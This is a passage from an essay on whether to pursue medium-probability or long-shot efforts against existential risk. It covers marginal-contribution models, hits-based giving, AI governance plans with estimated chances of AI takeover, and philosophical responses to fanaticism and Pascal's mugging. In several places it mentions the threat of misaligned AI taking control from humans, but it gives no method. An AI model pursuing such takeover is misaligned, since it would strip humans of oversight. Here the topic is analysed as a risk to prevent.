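The lower range includes both medium-probability routes and long shots, so a planner can't tell from history which kind a difficult new route is. But past cases do indicate which conditions justify a higher estimate: outsiders can check the danger for themselves, the people who must act would lose little by doing so, and one refusal wouldn't ruin the plan. Szilard's pact failed the third condition in April 1939, and Baruch's plan failed the second and third.

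## Do medium-probability routes beat long shots?

Yudkowsky argues for ignoring long shots because, when two routes would protect the same future, the one more likely to succeed is worth more, however large that future is. A donor who can fund only one route in full should therefore choose that one. The argument holds only if the payoffs are about equal and money and people can move between the routes.

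An advocate of a long shot can try to justify it by claiming a larger payoff. *Pascal's Muggle* prevents this by limiting the argument to payoffs no larger than the known universe. Without that limit, someone could claim that undiscovered physics might one day support a googolplex lives, and even a faint chance of that would outweigh a 5 percent chance of protecting the known universe. The limit excludes few real proposals, since asteroid telescopes, arms treaties and AI safety research all protect the same future.

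Smaller differences in payoff are common. A shelter that saves 10,000 people from a pandemic might leave humanity only a 50 percent chance of rebuilding, which makes its payoff half that of a vaccine that saves nearly everyone. A twofold difference could change which of two efforts is better if their chances of success are 5 percent and 4 percent, but not if they are 5 percent and 1 in 100,000.

Money and people often can't move freely between causes. An astronomer might add 1 in 10 million to the chance of stopping an asteroid but, after years of retraining, only 1 in 50 million to the chance of controlling advanced AI. She should stay in astronomy even if AI safety as a whole is more likely to succeed. Someone advising a donor who will give only to asteroid research should look for the best asteroid project.

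Medium probabilities are also easier to check. An estimate of 10 percent can be at most ten times too low, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, but an estimate of 1 in a million can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. Thirty independent failures in a row would cast serious doubt on an estimate of 10 percent, but it would take about 3 million failures to cast the same doubt on an estimate of 1 in a million. Long-shot estimates are therefore usually the least precise, and shrinking them towards a base rate changes them most.

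Long odds also make it harder to stay motivated. Saving 1,000 lives doesn't feel 1,000 times as good as saving one, so the chance of saving many lives does little to motivate someone who expects to fail. People working on a long shot may lose interest or convince themselves that their odds are better than they are. This varies between people, and some mathematicians happily spend decades on problems they don't expect to solve. Motivation is also less of a problem for donors, who don't have to work on the long shot every day.

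### Crowded and neglected routes

Hardly anyone can buy a whole route. Most people can add only themselves or some money to what others are already doing, so they need to compare marginal contributions. Suppose a route with x people has this chance of success:

p(x) = c·x/(x + k)

Here c is the limit the chance approaches as more people join, and k is the number of people needed to reach half of c. One more person adds about c·k/(x + k)² to the chance.

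| | Crowded route | Neglected route |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (c) | 30 percent | 1 percent |
| People needed to get halfway (k) | 1,000 | 50 |
| People now (x) | 2,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success now | 20 percent | 0.17 percent |
| One more person adds | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 7,200 |

One more person does about four times as much good on the neglected route as on the crowded one, even though the crowded route is 120 times as likely to succeed. The best choice for the next person is therefore a long shot. By the equal-marginal rule, new people should join the neglected route until it has about 72 people. Its chance of success will then be 0.59 percent, and it will stay below 1 percent however many people join.

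The likelier route still deserves most of the people. If nobody worked on either route, the first person would add 3 in 10,000 to the likelier route's chance of success, or 2 in 10,000 to the long shot's. About 225 people should join the likelier route before anyone starts on the long shot. If a planner could reassign all 2,010 people, the best division would put about 1,940 on the likelier route and 70 on the long shot. A new field should therefore staff likelier routes first, but someone who joins once those routes are crowded may do more good on a long shot.

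The neglected route's advantage depends on its ceiling, which is hard to estimate. If the ceiling is 0.24 percent instead of 1 percent, the advantage disappears, and an error of that size would be unsurprising for an idea that only ten people have studied. An idea may also be neglected because others examined it and found a fatal flaw. If there is an 80 percent chance that such a flaw makes the route unworkable, one more person adds only 1 in 36,000 on average, slightly less than on the crowded route. Someone drawn to a neglected idea should therefore find out why so few people work on it.

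### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky defended backing projects that will probably fail in *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy. He suspected that a small number of enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, as a few companies account for most of the profits in venture capital. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He argued that a funder who insists on strong evidence and expert agreement will miss many of the best opportunities.

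One of his examples is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which began in Mexico in the 1940s. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed high-yielding wheat there, and his admirers credit the resulting Green Revolution with saving more than a billion people from starvation. Another is the contraceptive pill. In the 1950s the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for most of the early research, which few other funders were willing to support.

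Suppose a fund makes 100 grants. Safe projects would each be certain to do 2 units of good, for a total of 200. Risky projects would each have an independent 2 percent chance of doing 200 units, for an expected total of 400. With the risky projects, the fund has a 13 percent chance of achieving nothing, but a 60 percent chance of doing more good than the safe projects would.

One objection is that Karnofsky picked his hits in hindsight, and nobody has a complete list of similar grants that failed. If the true chance of success in the example were 0.5 percent, the risky projects would achieve an expected 100 units, half as many as the safe ones. The fund's managers would still have a 39 percent chance of at least one hit to show donors.

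Hindsight also makes it hard to tell whether the famous hits were long shots. Researchers had known since the 1930s that the hormone progesterone could stop rabbits from ovulating, so McCormick was paying to develop an idea with some evidence behind it. A good plant breeder in the 1940s could reasonably hope to improve wheat, but nobody could foresee how many people the new varieties would feed. These examples may be better evidence that payoffs are hard to predict than that projects with tiny chances of success are worth funding.

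Karnofsky's 90 percent failure rate is consistent with a chance of success just under 10 percent, which counts as medium probability. His policy could extend to much longer odds, but the case for accepting them is weaker in existential risk work. In ordinary philanthropy, one hit can do thousands of times as much good as an average success, which compensates for a low chance. Routes that would each prevent the same extinction have the same payoff, so an unlikely one can't make up for its odds with a larger payoff. It needs some other advantage, such as being cheap or having few people working on it.

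### Routes that matter only if others fail

A fallback is valuable only when the main route fails. If a treaty has a 95 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe and a fallback would work in 30 percent of the cases where the treaty fails, the fallback adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of prevention. If the treaty has a 10 percent chance, the same fallback adds 27 points. Medium-probability routes usually fail, so their supporters have good reason to want fallbacks.

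The adjustment is modest in the example of the crowded and neglected routes. If either route would be enough and they are independent, the neglected route matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the crowded one fails. One more person on the neglected route then adds 1 in 9,000 to the chance of success instead of 1 in 7,200, and that route should grow to about 60 people instead of 72.

A fallback should be judged by its chance of success if the main route fails, which may differ from its chance in general. A treaty might fail because governments don't believe in the danger, and then they won't pay for shelters either. But it might also fail in a way that frightens people into supporting something stronger.

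The post *We need breadth first AI safety plans* asks for plans that still work if two of their three parts fail. It gives Google's safety plan as a partial example. The first line of defence in that plan is to train a model not to pursue harmful goals, and the second is to limit the damage if the training fails. Suppose the second line prevents harm in half the cases where training fails. It then raises the chance of avoiding harm by 10 percentage points if training works 80 percent of the time, and by 40 points if training works only 20 percent of the time.

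Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some routes are especially valuable under particular assumptions about how soon AI will automate AI research. If that happens only in the 2040s, today's safety researchers will have about 20 more years to improve their understanding and gather resources. A 15-year research programme could then be one of the best routes available, but it will finish too late to help if automation comes within three years.

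### Plans for different levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied this kind of reasoning to misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In October 2025 he described what people should do under different levels of political will. He also gave rough probabilities for each level and for AI taking control from humans at that level.

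| Plan | Political will | Chance of the situation | Chance of AI takeover in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years | 5 percent | 7 percent |
| B | The US government makes a larger American lead a top priority, which allows one to three years for safety work | 10 percent | 13 percent |
| C | The leading company spends much of a lead of several months on safety | 25 percent | 20 percent |
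| D | The leading company mostly races, but a small group inside it works on safety | 45 percent | 45 percent |
| E | Companies make almost no serious effort | 15 percent | 75 percent |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 38 percent chance of takeover. A person can lower it by making one of these situations safer or by making a better situation more likely. Safety research that cut the risk under Plan D from 45 to 44 percent would lower the total by 0.45 percentage points. The same one-point cut under Plan A would lower it by only 0.05, because Plan A's situation is so unlikely. But a campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total by 0.38, nearly as much as the research under Plan D.

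Plan D's higher probability, 45 percent against Plan A's 5 percent, is therefore not enough reason to concentrate on Plan D and ignore Plan A. People have to judge whether a given amount of work is more likely to raise the chance of an international agreement by one percentage point or to lower the risk inside a racing company by one point. Greenblatt's figures show what each change would be worth, but not how much work it would take.

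Greenblatt later helped write AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends a version of Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The scenario also changes Plan B to involve sabotaging China's AI programme and adds a Plan S, which stops frontier development altogether.

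The odds in the next table come from a supplement by another co-author, Eli Lifland, as reported in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). The two middle columns are Lifland's own estimates and assume someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range among five of the authors.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
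|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72 percent | 42 percent | 3–15 percent |
| B: sabotage of China's programme | 50 percent | 25 percent | 8–15 percent |
| C+: slowdown through US regulation | 45 percent | 25 percent | 8–25 percent |
| C: leading company slows down alone | 40 percent | 20 percent | 10–20 percent |
| D: race | 25 percent | 10 percent | 25–50 percent |

On these figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 points, while moving it to Plan C+ (US regulation) raises the chance by 0.20 points. A campaigner would therefore reduce the risk of takeover more by working on US regulation if the same effort would raise its probability more than 2.35 times as much as Plan A's. For the chance of a great future, the threshold is a little over two times. Lifland says he isn't confident in the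 precise estimates, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

The odds of Plan A are uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5 to 20 percent. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. For someone deciding whether to campaign, the starting odds matter less than how much campaigning would raise them. Raising Plan A's chance from 3 to 4 percent does as much good as raising it from 15 to 16, if the added percentage point replaces the same alternative outcome.

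The authors also disagree about how dangerous each plan is. For Plan C, Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover at about 20 percent, the same as in 2025, while Kokotajlo and Larsen put it at about 70. For Plan D, Greenblatt's figure is 45 percent and Kokotajlo's is 90. Moving from Plan D to Plan C would lower the risk by about 25 points on Greenblatt's figures and 20 on Kokotajlo's. These estimates come from different parts of the project and may not rest on exactly the same assumptions. If they are comparable, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree much more about the level of risk than about how much this change would reduce it.

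In 2026, Greenblatt gave Plan D a 28 percent chance of happening, down from 45 percent a year earlier. The project had redrawn the boundaries between the plans, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that he had become more hopeful.

### Criticism of Plan A

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects responses from people who work on AI. Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction was that "too many low probability things have to go right", but he then decided that this showed how hard the problem was and that the plan was still good. His first reaction deserves more weight than he gave it, because even the best plan anyone has written can be a poor use of a particular person's time if more effort can't supply its missing steps.

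One such step is China's consent. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz argues that China might accept equality with the United States in AI, but not permanent American superiority. Mowshowitz replies that if this is true, there may be no terms both countries would accept, though he notes that many past agreements looked impossible until governments signed them. The Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons failed over a similar conflict. If no acceptable terms exist, Plan A's marginal contributions are close to zero, however large its payoff would have been.

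Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because a worse version would still help. He thinks verification and strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. Suppose a campaign has a 5 percent chance of winning the full plan and a separate 15 percent chance of winning a partial version with a third of the benefit. The partial version then contributes as much expected value as the full one, so counting only complete success would undervalue the campaign by half.

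Nate Soares of MIRI gives a different reason for attempting Plan A. He doubts that it would work as written, because people and AIs working together on alignment would probably reach wrong answers. But the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance. *AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for Plan S but predicts that a complete halt would eventually break down. If Soares is right, most of Plan A's value lies in making a switch to Plan S possible, so its own chance of success is a poor measure of that value.

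Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know whether superintelligence is coming soon, and thinks a slowdown would have large downsides and little benefit if it isn't. He prefers to promote defences that are worth having either way, such as secure hardware and resistance to pandemics. These are a sensible fallback for someone as uncertain as he is. Mowshowitz agrees that they are worth pursuing, but doubts they would be enough if superintelligence does arrive.

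Even people who favour Plan A have reason to prepare for its failure. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote a roadmap for a responsible company in Plan C's situation, where it leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, they admit that takeover by a misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice. They offer the roadmap as a way to use limited resources well, and they expect companies to act much less reasonably in practice.

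Under their roadmap, the company would also use its AI systems to buy time, for instance by developing better ways to verify international agreements and by showing governments the dangers. This would make Plan C safer and could lead to a move to Plan A or B. Because the same work contributes to several plans, comparing them as if each needed its own staff would underestimate the work's value.

The *AI 2040* team has since moved towards starting with the likelier steps. In August 2026 they suggested that the United States might begin with domestic regulation and then try to extend it to other countries. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. The US government could regulate American companies without China's prior agreement. If that worked, it could invite China to match the regulation,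 and the domestic campaign would have made the international deal more likely.

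## What should people do if only long shots remain?

Yudkowsky's 2013 argument assumed that people had something better to do than chase a tiny chance. By 2022 he doubted this. On 1 April that year he published the LessWrong post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". According to a clarification he endorsed, only the title and one of the answers were April Fool's jokes. A reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, identifies three claims in the post: humanity is very likely doomed, because nobody has a plausible plan for making advanced AI safe; people should still maximise the log odds of survival; and they should do so by thinking of the work as dying with dignity.

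Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of extinction. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts about as much as raising it from 1 to 2 percent, and about 17 times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. People who think the odds are terrible can therefore still see progress. If everyone agrees how bad things are, the scale doesn't change which plan is best, since a plan with a higher chance of survival also has higher log odds.

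The log-odds scale can mislead someone who is unsure how likely survival is. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 50 percent. One project would double the chance if it is 0.1 percent, and another would add one percentage point if it is 50 percent. The first project raises the average log odds more, but the second adds ten times as much to the overall chance of survival.

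The reply describes talk of dying as demotivating and suggests a phrase from card games instead. A losing player's "outs" are the draws that could still win the game, and a sensible player acts as if one of them will come. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that the framing matters because people who see no option with a decent chance often do nothing instead of choosing the option with the best chance.

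### The argument over giving up

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that someone who considered the work futile would show more dignity by getting what other value they could from the time left. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that a few years or decades of anyone's experience matter too little, compared with the long-term future, for quitting to make sense. He thought giving up would be reasonable if the long-term future mattered only 10 or 1,000 times as much, but that the difference is far larger and people find it hard to appreciate how much.

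Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, answered that human values are nothing like utilitarianism. She would not accept a year of torture, for example, to raise the chance of a good future by an astronomically small amount. She might have given up alignment research if she had shared Yudkowsky's apparent odds, but she thought the odds were better than that. Bensinger said he would accept a year of torture to create ten planets of thriving civilisations. He admitted that ten planets for certain tempted him more than a tiny chance of a whole universe of them, but blamed this on an irrational attachment to certainty and the difficulty of imagining large quantities. Kosoy replied that she would choose her own child over an intergalactic network of civilisations she would never hear from.

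That last choice involves no small probabilities, so the two of them disagree partly about how much strangers count. This disagreement matters even if we ignore future generations. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, so reducing everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $100 per person. That is $400 for a family of four, too little to justify a career, but $800 billion for eight billion people.

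Another commenter was puzzled that anyone from MIRI would multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and quoted Yudkowsky's 2013 post against it. Bensinger distinguished choosing between ways to improve the future from deciding whether to give up on it altogether. In the first case, he thought people should prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance to a one-in-a-million chance. In the second, he thought humanity's odds were nowhere near bad enough to justify giving up. He called 1 in 100 obviously too high a chance to abandon, but thought hard work would obviously not be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival from 1 in a googolplex to 5 in a googolplex.

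### Fifty thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why no theory comfortably handles cases where only long shots remain. It imagines a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years. After each trade, he offers another that multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

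| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37 percent |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 20,000 | 10^20,000 | About 1 in 490 million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected years accepts all 50,000 trades and almost certainly dies that night. Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first.

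Beckstead and Thomas describe three possible responses. A person can be reckless and agree that the last ticket is best. A person can be timid and refuse some trade that lowers the probability of winning only slightly, however much larger the prize. Or a person can give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They can then prefer each ticket to the one before and the first ticket to the last, but they might keep paying small fees to swap tickets and end up back where they started. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, though they think their results are a fair reason to take that option more seriously.

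Philosophers more often call recklessness "fanaticism". A fanatic holds that, for any sure good, some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good is better.

### The case for fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends this view in his paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He accepts that it sounds absurd but argues that the alternatives are worse. Anyone who rejects it has to give up either transitivity or a weak principle that a big enough gain can compensate for a slight loss of probability. They also have to let what they should do now depend on events that nobody can affect, far away or long ago. And they may make judgements that they know they would reverse if they learned more.

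Beckstead and Thomas give an example of how hard it is to refuse long shots. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000, except that in one out of every hundred wins a fault reduces the number to 999. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault occurs. After 1,000 such improvements, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and saves nobody if the fault occurs. Someone timid enough to prefer the original raffle must say which improvement made it worse, even though each one saves ten times as many people in 99 percent of wins and only one fewer in the rest.

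Fanatics have problems of their own. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic can construct a gamble that they prefer to every one of its possible prizes. Whatever they won, they would trade it for another try at the same gamble. A fanatic also has to prefer any chance of infinite value, however small, to any finite good. Suppose a future civilisation of fanatics is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They would probably still devote nearly all their resources to searching for it, although the same resources could build an excellent and lasting society.

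Pursuing long shots may make little difference to what people should do today. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the best way to pursue an infinite payoff is probably to help humanity survive and flourish, since a flourishing civilisation is best placed to find one. But the reasons for acting would change. The main reason to prevent climate change would be a remote hope of infinite value, and the harm to future generations would hardly count.

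### Limits on value

The most natural way to avoid fanaticism is to deny that value can grow without limit. If nothing could be worth more than a trillion lives, a chance below 1 in a trillion is never worth giving up one certain life, whatever the promised payoff. If the limit is 10^30 lives, the threshold is 1 in 10^30. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a survey of such proposals, notes that nobody knows where the limit would be and that it could be very high.

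A limit also has odd effects at everyday probabilities. In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second option increases the prize for heads to 10^80 years but adds one second of misery to tails. If ten billion years is close to the limit, the extra years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away, so the first option is better. The limit can also make the value of helping people on Earth depend on how well things have gone in distant galaxies. If the universe is already near the limit, ending extreme poverty adds almost no value.

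*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that a limit on how valuable an outcome can be may favour a choice that is better for nobody and worse for some people, if an outcome's value depends on the sum of everyone's welfare. Suppose a billion people can either each have one extra happy year for certain, or take a single shared gamble with an even chance of giving each of them three extra years and otherwise none. If every extra year is equally good for the person who lives it, the gamble is better for each of them. But if a billion extra years already brings the world close to the limit, three billion adds almost nothing more, so the limit favours the certain year.

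Believing that value has a limit may not protect a person from fanaticism. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident that value has a limit and 1 percent confident that it doesn't, and treats uncertainty about ethics like any other uncertainty, by averaging. The contribution of the 1 percent to that average grows without limit as the payoff grows, so for a large enough payoff it decides the result. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that on this approach any confidence in a fanatical theory makes a person's preferences fanatical. Baker (2024) discusses the same weakness in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. One way to avoid it is to follow only the theory that seems most likely, but then a person who was 51 percent confident in one theory would ignore the other 49 percent.

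### Ignoring small chances

People can also keep value unlimited and ignore small probabilities. As earlier examples showed, a simple cut-off gives individuals and groups different answers, and its answers also depend on how finely people describe an outcome. Beckstead and Thomas therefore examine tail discounting, which resembles Kosonen's rule, described earlier. If the very best or very worst outcomes have a combined probability below the cut-off, they count only to break ties.

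This fixes the worst faults but leaves a strange jump at the cut-off, where saving one life with a probability just above it is at least as good as creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. The approach also allows bets that look as bad as the ones it forbids. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, a person should still give up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of something sufficiently large.

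Tail discounting treats two kinds of long shot differently. If humanity has a 40 percent chance of survival and one person can raise it by 1 in a million, survival is not in the tail, and the small increase counts in full. But if humanity's whole chance of survival is 1 in a million, tail discounting sets survival aside, and doubling the chance would matter only as a tie-breaker. In 2022 Yudkowsky was pessimistic about the chance of survival itself, so a tail discounter who agreed with him would need to know how low that chance was before deciding whether to keep trying to raise it.

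*Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* also covers proposals based on how often similar bets are repeated. Kaj Sotala suggests ignoring an event if a person making similar bets throughout their life would expect it to happen less than once. This rule suits a gambler spending their own money, but it is less suitable for existential risk because later generations can keep making such bets and other people can benefit when one succeeds.

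A commenter on the survey proposed the Kelly criterion, a rule for growing a gambler's wealth as quickly as possible over many bets. If a bet wins k times the stake with probability p, the gambler should stake p − (1 − p)/k of their wealth, which is never more than p. Someone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success would spend at most 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour career on it. But the rule assumes that winnings pay for later bets, and nobody can reinvest a prevented catastrophe. Extinction is also more like losing nearly everything than like missing a prize, and as another commenter pointed out, people following the rule would pay heavily to avoid even a tiny chance of such a loss.

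*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by questioning the need for any rule for weighing tiny probabilities of enormous values. It argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when enormous values lead it to bad results. That is a reasonable answer to the devil's offers in Beckstead and Thomas's thought experiment, but it is less useful to someone choosing a career, who still has to judge whether the values involved are large enough to make the theory fail.

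### Background uncertainty

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to explain why people may refuse extreme long shots without choosing a probability cut-off in advance. He starts from a principle that almost everyone accepts, that people should never choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level.

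This principle settles few choices on its own. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. The gamble gives a better chance of gaining two lives, but doing nothing gives a better chance of losing none, so neither dominates. Tarsney proposes considering the total value of the world, which also depends on countless things the person cannot affect. Nobody knows this background value, even roughly.

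For any level of total value, winning the gamble lifts the world to that level if the background is up to two lives short of it. Losing drops the world below that level if the background is less than one life above it. Winning and losing are equally likely, but the first range is twice as wide. So if the uncertainty about the background is spread widely and smoothly enough, the gamble raises the chance of reaching every level, and a person who cares about the total must take it.

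In Tarsney's example, a person is 95 percent sure of the background value to within a range of 1,000 lives. A gamble with a 50 percent chance of causing one death has a positive expected value only if its chance of saving two lives exceeds 25 percent, and it dominates doing nothing only if that chance exceeds about 25.2 percent. The principle is almost as strict here as maximising expected value. If the gamble could instead save 2,000 lives, its expected value is positive when the chance of saving them exceeds 0.025 percent, but it dominates doing nothing only when that chance exceeds 0.3 percent. Between those two probabilities, people may take the gamble or do nothing.

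The same reasoning gives a limit for long shots. If the background value is spread evenly over a range of a billion lives, saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching any level in the middle of that range by 1 in a billion. A long shot can't raise it by more than its own chance of success, however large the payoff. If its chance of success is below 1 in a billion, the long shot doesn't dominate, and a person may save the one life instead. Tarsney thinks the real uncertainty is at least this large, so he expects the limit to be no higher than about 1 in a billion. He says people could more plausibly refuse a long shot with a 1 in 10^30 chance of success.

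This limit depends on what the person gives up. If the alternative would save 1,000 lives for certain, the limit rises to about 1 in a million. It therefore applies almost equally to individuals and groups, unlike fixed cut-offs. If a thousand people each give up one life's worth of good for a 1 in 10 billion chance, their chance falls below the limit by the same factor whether they decide separately or together.

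The proposal has two weaknesses. It permits people to refuse a long shot below the limit but gives no guidance on whether they should. It also makes their duties depend on matters such as the number of galaxies, because a larger universe makes the background more uncertain and the limit lower. Critics of bounded value object to the same kind of dependence in that view. Tarsney can reply that his principle is much harder to reject than a limit on value, but people who care about the difference they make, rather than the world's total value, have no reason to include the background.

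### Does blocking the mugger rule out ordinary behaviour?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, considered many of these answers in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the main efforts against existential risk "shelter within the herd", meaning that it is hard to find a good reason to refuse Pascal's mugger that also rules out these efforts but not ordinary behaviour.

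He tests this on research into AI safety, which he considers the most speculative of those efforts. In published models, one researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe is comparable to the chance that some ordinary precautions prevent harm. American roads have about ten deaths per billion miles, and going without a seatbelt roughly doubles the risk, so wearing one on a 100-mile drive has about a 1 in a million chance of saving a life. An average vote has an even lower chance of deciding a presidential election. A cut-off high enough to exclude the researcher's work could therefore also exclude wearing a seatbelt and voting.

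Kokotajlo argues that limits on value give a similar result. It would be a suspicious coincidence if value grew in proportion to the number of people helped, up to roughly the world's present population, and then levelled off. If it levels off much earlier, the case for voting is also weaker, because voting can affect hundreds of millions of people. If it levels off much later, preventing extinction keeps most of its value.

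The comparison with seatbelts is weaker than it looks. A commenter pointed out that the average American drives about 10,000 miles a year. On the same figures, always wearing a seatbelt has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving the driver's life each year, or 1 in 200 over 50 years. Someone who judges a lifetime of similar choices together can therefore keep wearing a seatbelt and still reject a career with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Voting and wearing a seatbelt also take very little time or effort. Kokotajlo's example of nuclear safety is better, because engineers spend many hours and a lot of money reducing risks that are already very small.

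Kokotajlo accepts that his defence does not cover a project whose chance of success is many orders of magnitude lower than its supporters believe. The dispute over such a project is about evidence rather than decision theory. Lewis, who defends acting on chances of 1 in a million, likewise finds it counterintuitive to treat a 10^-20 chance of 10^40 units of value as equal to 10^20 units for certain.

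### Where the theories disagree

A fair comparison has to include what people could do instead. Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000, and someone could donate $2 million over a career. Their donations would almost certainly save 400 lives, which they would give up by choosing to work on existential risk. The table compares two careers and two research programmes, using estimates from earlier sections. The last column divides the chance of averting a catastrophe by the number of lives given up.

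| Effort | Chance of averting a catastrophe | Lives given up | Chance per life given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career, running example | 1 in 100,000 | 400 | 1 in 40 million |
| Career, Wiblin's lowest figure | 1 in a billion | 400 | 1 in 400 billion |
| $1 billion of AI safety work, 5 percent risk of extinction | 1 in 2,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 400 million |
| The same work, 0.1 percent risk | 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 20 billion |

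If only the eight billion people alive today count, an effort has a higher expected value than the health charity when the last figure is greater than 1 in 8 billion. The first career and the first research programme meet this condition. Their figures are also above Tarsney's limit of 1 in a billion, though the programme's only narrowly, so supporting them does not require fanaticism. A limit on value would change the answer only if it made eight billion lives worth far less than eight billion times as much as one life.

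The other two efforts fail both tests, so the case for them depends on future generations and on how to weigh small chances. Tarsney's principle makes them optional if the background spread is a billion lives, but they pass if it is 100 trillion and enough future lives are at stake. Fixed cut-offs such as Condorcet's and Buffon's sort the efforts differently because they depend only on the chance of success, not on what people give up.

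Real efforts therefore fall on both sides of the line, and uncertainty about their chances matters more than the choice between most of the theories. The two research programmes differ only in the assumed risk of extinction, but that difference puts one of them in the disputed range. Whole routes fall in that range less often. A route with a 1 in 1,000 chance passes every cut-off mentioned here, although its cost still matters.

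These disputes are about whether to choose a long shot over some other good, such as saving lives now or enjoying the time left, and they give little reason to disagree about which long shot to choose. If two plans would protect the same future with the same resources, the one with the higher chance of success dominates the other. Fanatics, tail discounters and people who believe value has a limit can all accept that. Only a crude cut-off that counts both chances as zero would rank the plans equally.

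People may also give an idea a low chance of success because they don't know whether it is sound. Suppose an idea has a 1 percent chance of being sound and, if it is, a 1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000, which makes it a long shot. A cheap study that can show whether it is sound has a 1 percent chance of finding a medium-probability route. A group that could test 100 such independent ideas would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that is sound.

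## How can separate groups act as one portfolio?

An organisation testing 100 ideas could list them and assign each to somebody. A hundred separate organisations have no shared list, so several may test the same idea while nobody tests another. Most work on existential risk happens this way, because nobody is in charge of all the governments, companies, charities and donors that do it.

### Why separate groups make a poor portfolio

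Donors who share a goal tend to crowd into one charity until more money does little good, which is why *Philanthropic diversification* stresses coordination. Suppose 20 donors have $1 million each, and four projects can each use $5 million well. If the donors all slightly prefer the same project and give on the same day, it gets $20 million and can use only a quarter of it well, while the other three get nothing. If they give one after another and can see what earlier donors gave, all four projects get $5 million.

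People correct their career choices more slowly than their donations. Students who read this year that a field is short of staff may finish their training at the same time several years later, when the shortage is over.

Shared needs have the opposite problem, because each donor may wait for another to pay. Suppose ten donors would all benefit from a laboratory that develops ways to verify AI treaties, and any one of them could pay for it. Each values the laboratory at twice its cost but would rather spend their own money on a favourite project. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the donors can't talk and all behave alike, the stable outcome is for each to hold back with a probability q that makes paying and waiting equally attractive. With n donors, a cost of c and a benefit to each donor of b:

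q^(n − 1) = c/b

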